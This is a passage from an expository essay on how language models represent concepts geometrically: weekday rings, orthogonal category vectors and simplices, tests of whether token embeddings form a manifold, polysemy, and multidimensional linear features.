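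Time of day did not fill the gaps between days. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Gupta and colleagues also had the model predict the hour a train leaves. Moving the weekday halfway to the next day changed the prediction by about a minute at most. A shift of the same length along an early-to-late direction outside the ring changed it by more than an hour. Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring, not towards the other day.

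Weekdays are a favourable case for finding separate states because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues also found that the output scores of the weekday tokens explain part of the step pattern. They leave continuous properties such as colour for later work. Even so, their result is a reason not to read a position halfway along a scale as half of the property.

Uneven spacing does less harm to a ranking. Suppose five tokens with evenly increasing ratings are evenly spaced along a half circle. On the direction from one end to the other, they score -1, -0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1. The order is right, although the outer steps are less than half as large as the inner ones. A direction can rank points on a curve correctly as long as the score keeps rising along the curve. For such properties, the share of pairs in the right order is a fairer measure than a correlation, which the bend lowers even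 when the order is right.

### Categories and their subcategories

Being an animal has no natural opposite, so there is no second pole to subtract. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend their earlier account of word pairs to such categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The extended account again concerns unembedding vectors, after centring and whitening.

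They start from the requirement that adding a perfect "animal" direction to the final activation should make animals more probable without favouring dogs over cats. All animal tokens must therefore have the same dot product with the direction, and for a suitable origin all other tokens have a dot product of zero. "Cat" is then exactly as much an animal as "dog", and the order of animals in a ranking is noise. Because the dot product has a fixed size, the category gets a vector with a definite length instead of only a direction.

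A small example meets these conditions. Let animal = (1, 0), mammal = (1, 1) and bird = (1, -1):

| Token | Vector | Dot product with animal | Dot product with mammal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| eagle | (1, -1) | 1 | 0 |
| chair | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In general, the difference between the vectors for a subcategory and its parent is orthogonal to the parent's vector, because making the output more about animals should not favour mammals over birds. For example, mammal − animal = (0, 1) and bird − mammal = (0, -2) are both orthogonal to animal, although mammal itself has a cosine of 0.71 with animal.

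The vectors of k subcategories form the corners of a simplex with k − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three subcategories or a tetrahedron for four. Projecting the triangle for mammals, birds and fish onto one line may put birds in the middle, but this doesn't show that birds are intermediate between mammals and fish.

Park and colleagues tested the account in Gemma-2B on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and scaled the scores so that members should get 1 and other words 0. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

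Adding the plant-to-animal difference to activations raised the log odds of animal tokens against plant tokens by 5.1 on average. The log odds of reptile tokens against mammal tokens changed by only -0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across token pairs. At the last layer, the change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with a difference of unembedding vectors, so these results are not independent evidence.

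*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found similar right angles and simplices for nonsense categories and for an untrained unembedding table. Joy and sadness also looked orthogonal, although they are opposites. Park replied that the plot had left out the vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, so the method does not always produce right angles. But the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, which is surprising for opposites.

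Park and colleagues also included controls. When they replaced the parent with a random category, the right angles disappeared. Shuffled vectors still produced right angles, but only because a subcategory's words are also on its parent's list. When the researchers drew the words for parent and subcategory separately, only the real vectors still produced them. This is good evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

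The simplices are weaker evidence, because any three points not on one line form a triangle. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* relates them to neural collapse, a general effect of training classifiers in which the last layer moves each class to its own corner of a simplex. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports triangles and tetrahedra for related languages. More informatively, it finds that the distances between the corners reflect how similar the languages are, which membership alone would not predict.

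### One line for every kind of token

Grand and colleagues ranked animals, cities and mythological creatures on the same line for size. Suppose that each token vector is

t = s d + c

where s is the token's size, d is a direction of length one and c is a vector shared by all tokens of the same kind. The projection score is then

t · d = s + c · d

The ranking is correct within one kind, but the term c · d can put every insect above every mammal. Subtracting each kind's mean vector removes this term, but it also removes the real difference in size between insects and mammals.

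If the direction d differs between kinds, subtracting each kind's mean does not help. A researcher can check for this by fitting a direction to rated animals and testing it on cities. Such a difference, along with the narrow range of city sizes, could have contributed to the poor results for ranking cities by size.

Opposition between words may vary in the same way. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) looked for signs of opposition in the differences between word vectors. He cites an earlier proposal that different pairs of opposites differ along different dimensions. When no test word had appeared in training, a linear classifier distinguished antonyms from synonyms with 47 to 52% accuracy, and a small neural network did so with 64 to 85%.

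A simpler explanation for the linear classifier's failure, however, is that opposition is symmetric. Both big − small and small − big are differences between opposites, but they point in opposite directions. When the order within pairs is arbitrary, no direction can separate antonyms from synonyms, even if every pair of opposites differs along the same line.

### Do token embeddings form a smooth surface?

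In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the input embeddings of four models for a more basic regularity, whether they lie on a manifold. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a ball. If tokens are evenly spread on a flat k-dimensional surface, the number within a distance r of a given token grows as rᵏ, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r gives a straight line with slope k. A sudden change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface at that token.

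| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but passing does not show that a token's neighbourhood is smooth. The estimated dimension also varies widely, from 20 to 531 across the middle half of GPT-2's tokens at short distances. The test assumes a limit on how sharply the manifold curves, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting plots, so a failure does not rule out a manifold that curves more sharply.

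Scoring existing tokens does not require a manifold, because a dot product is defined for any set of points. Smoothness matters more when a researcher moves a token to an unoccupied point and expects an intermediate meaning there. Robinson and colleagues predict from theory that prompts with irregular tokens produce less stable answers, but they do not test this experimentally.

### Several senses, several pieces

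Some of the irregular tokens have more than one use, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. Training adjusts a token's single vector at every occurrence, so the vector for "bank" is roughly an average of its senses, weighted by how often each occurs:

bank ≈ 0.9 bank(money) + 0.1 bank(river)

If a word's vector is a weighted average of the vectors for its senses, its projection score is the same weighted average of their scores. Suppose the money sense of "bank" scores -0.1 on a direction towards nature and the river sense scores 0.3. With invented weights of 0.9 for money and 0.1 for river, "bank" scores -0.06, which describes neither sense.

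The rarer sense can remain detectable after averaging. If the two sense vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the vector for "bank" has a cosine of 0.99 with the money sense and 0.11 with the river sense. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, 0.11 is far above what random directions would typically give. But a researcher can find the river sense only with a direction for it, and a ranking by kindness or danger mixes the senses without any indication that it has done so.

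Words that the model splits have the opposite problem, since they have no vector of their own. Kozlowski and colleagues lost 16% of their words this way, and the loss is skewed toward rare words, which models tend to split. Averaging the vectors of the pieces is a poor substitute. If a model splits "unkind" into "un" and "kind", the average lies close to "kind". Robinson and colleagues mention the token "aunder", which becomes meaningful only when "l" precedes it, and even then "launder" can refer to clothes or money.

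Activations solve both problems in principle, since later layers combine the pieces and take the context into account. Researchers average activations over many sentences to get one vector per word. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025) describes a study by Turton and others that ran 250 sentences per word through BERT. The averages predicted human ratings better than static embeddings, and using ten sentences chosen by hand to match the intended sense worked better still.

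The score now depends on both the layer and the choice of sentences. Averaging over unselected sentences mixes the senses again. A more specific context does not always help. Carter and colleagues compared vectors for "charcoal" with vectors for "the brightness of charcoal" and found that the added context did not improve predictions of people's ratings.

Context can also shift activations in ways unrelated to the word. In natural text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the ring. Putting all seven weekdays into each text and subtracting their average activation reduced the scatter to 0.23. Researchers who score activations can similarly place every word in the same sentences and subtract each sentence's mean.

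A more radical objection is that a concept has no fixed vector to recover. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work on numbers in which Hu and others argue that concepts consist of relations that stay stable across contexts.

### Several directions together

Defenders of linear representations can accept most of these cases. Engels and colleagues themselves call their circles linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions. They reject only the claim that every such subspace is a line. In their revised hypothesis, an activation is a sum

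x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a weekday, and the columns of Vᵢ are the directions that carry them. Only a few features are active at a time, and the subspaces of different features are almost at right angles. Two directions then capture the weekday, and k − 1 capture a category with k values.

The weaker claim is also easier to satisfy. Any seven vectors lie in a subspace of at most six dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so finding such a subspace is informative only if it has far fewer than six dimensions. The claim must also state how the model or the researcher may combine the scores. Suppose that tokens at (1, 1) and (-1, -1) have a property and tokens at (1, -1) and (-1, 1) lack it. No direction separates the two groups, but the product of the coordinates does. This case supports the weaker claim if any function of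 the coordinates is allowed, but it is a counterexample if only weighted sums are allowed.

Some results would count against the claim even if it allows any function. The number of directions needed to predict a property for held-out words might keep growing as researchers add words. A subspace fitted in one kind of text might fail in another, while a nonlinear classifier trained on the same examples still succeeds. Or a model might keep using a property after researchers delete every subspace from which a new probe can read it. Jiang's network may be such a case, because it still solved its bracket task when linear probes had failed, though a nonlinear probe might have found the property in a small subspace.

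Engels and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Csordás and others report that recurrent neural networks, an older design than transformers, store sequences in nonlinear representations. For language models, there is still little evidence either way. Engels and colleagues do not know why their search found so few interpretable multidimensional features. Such features may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, or the method may miss them.
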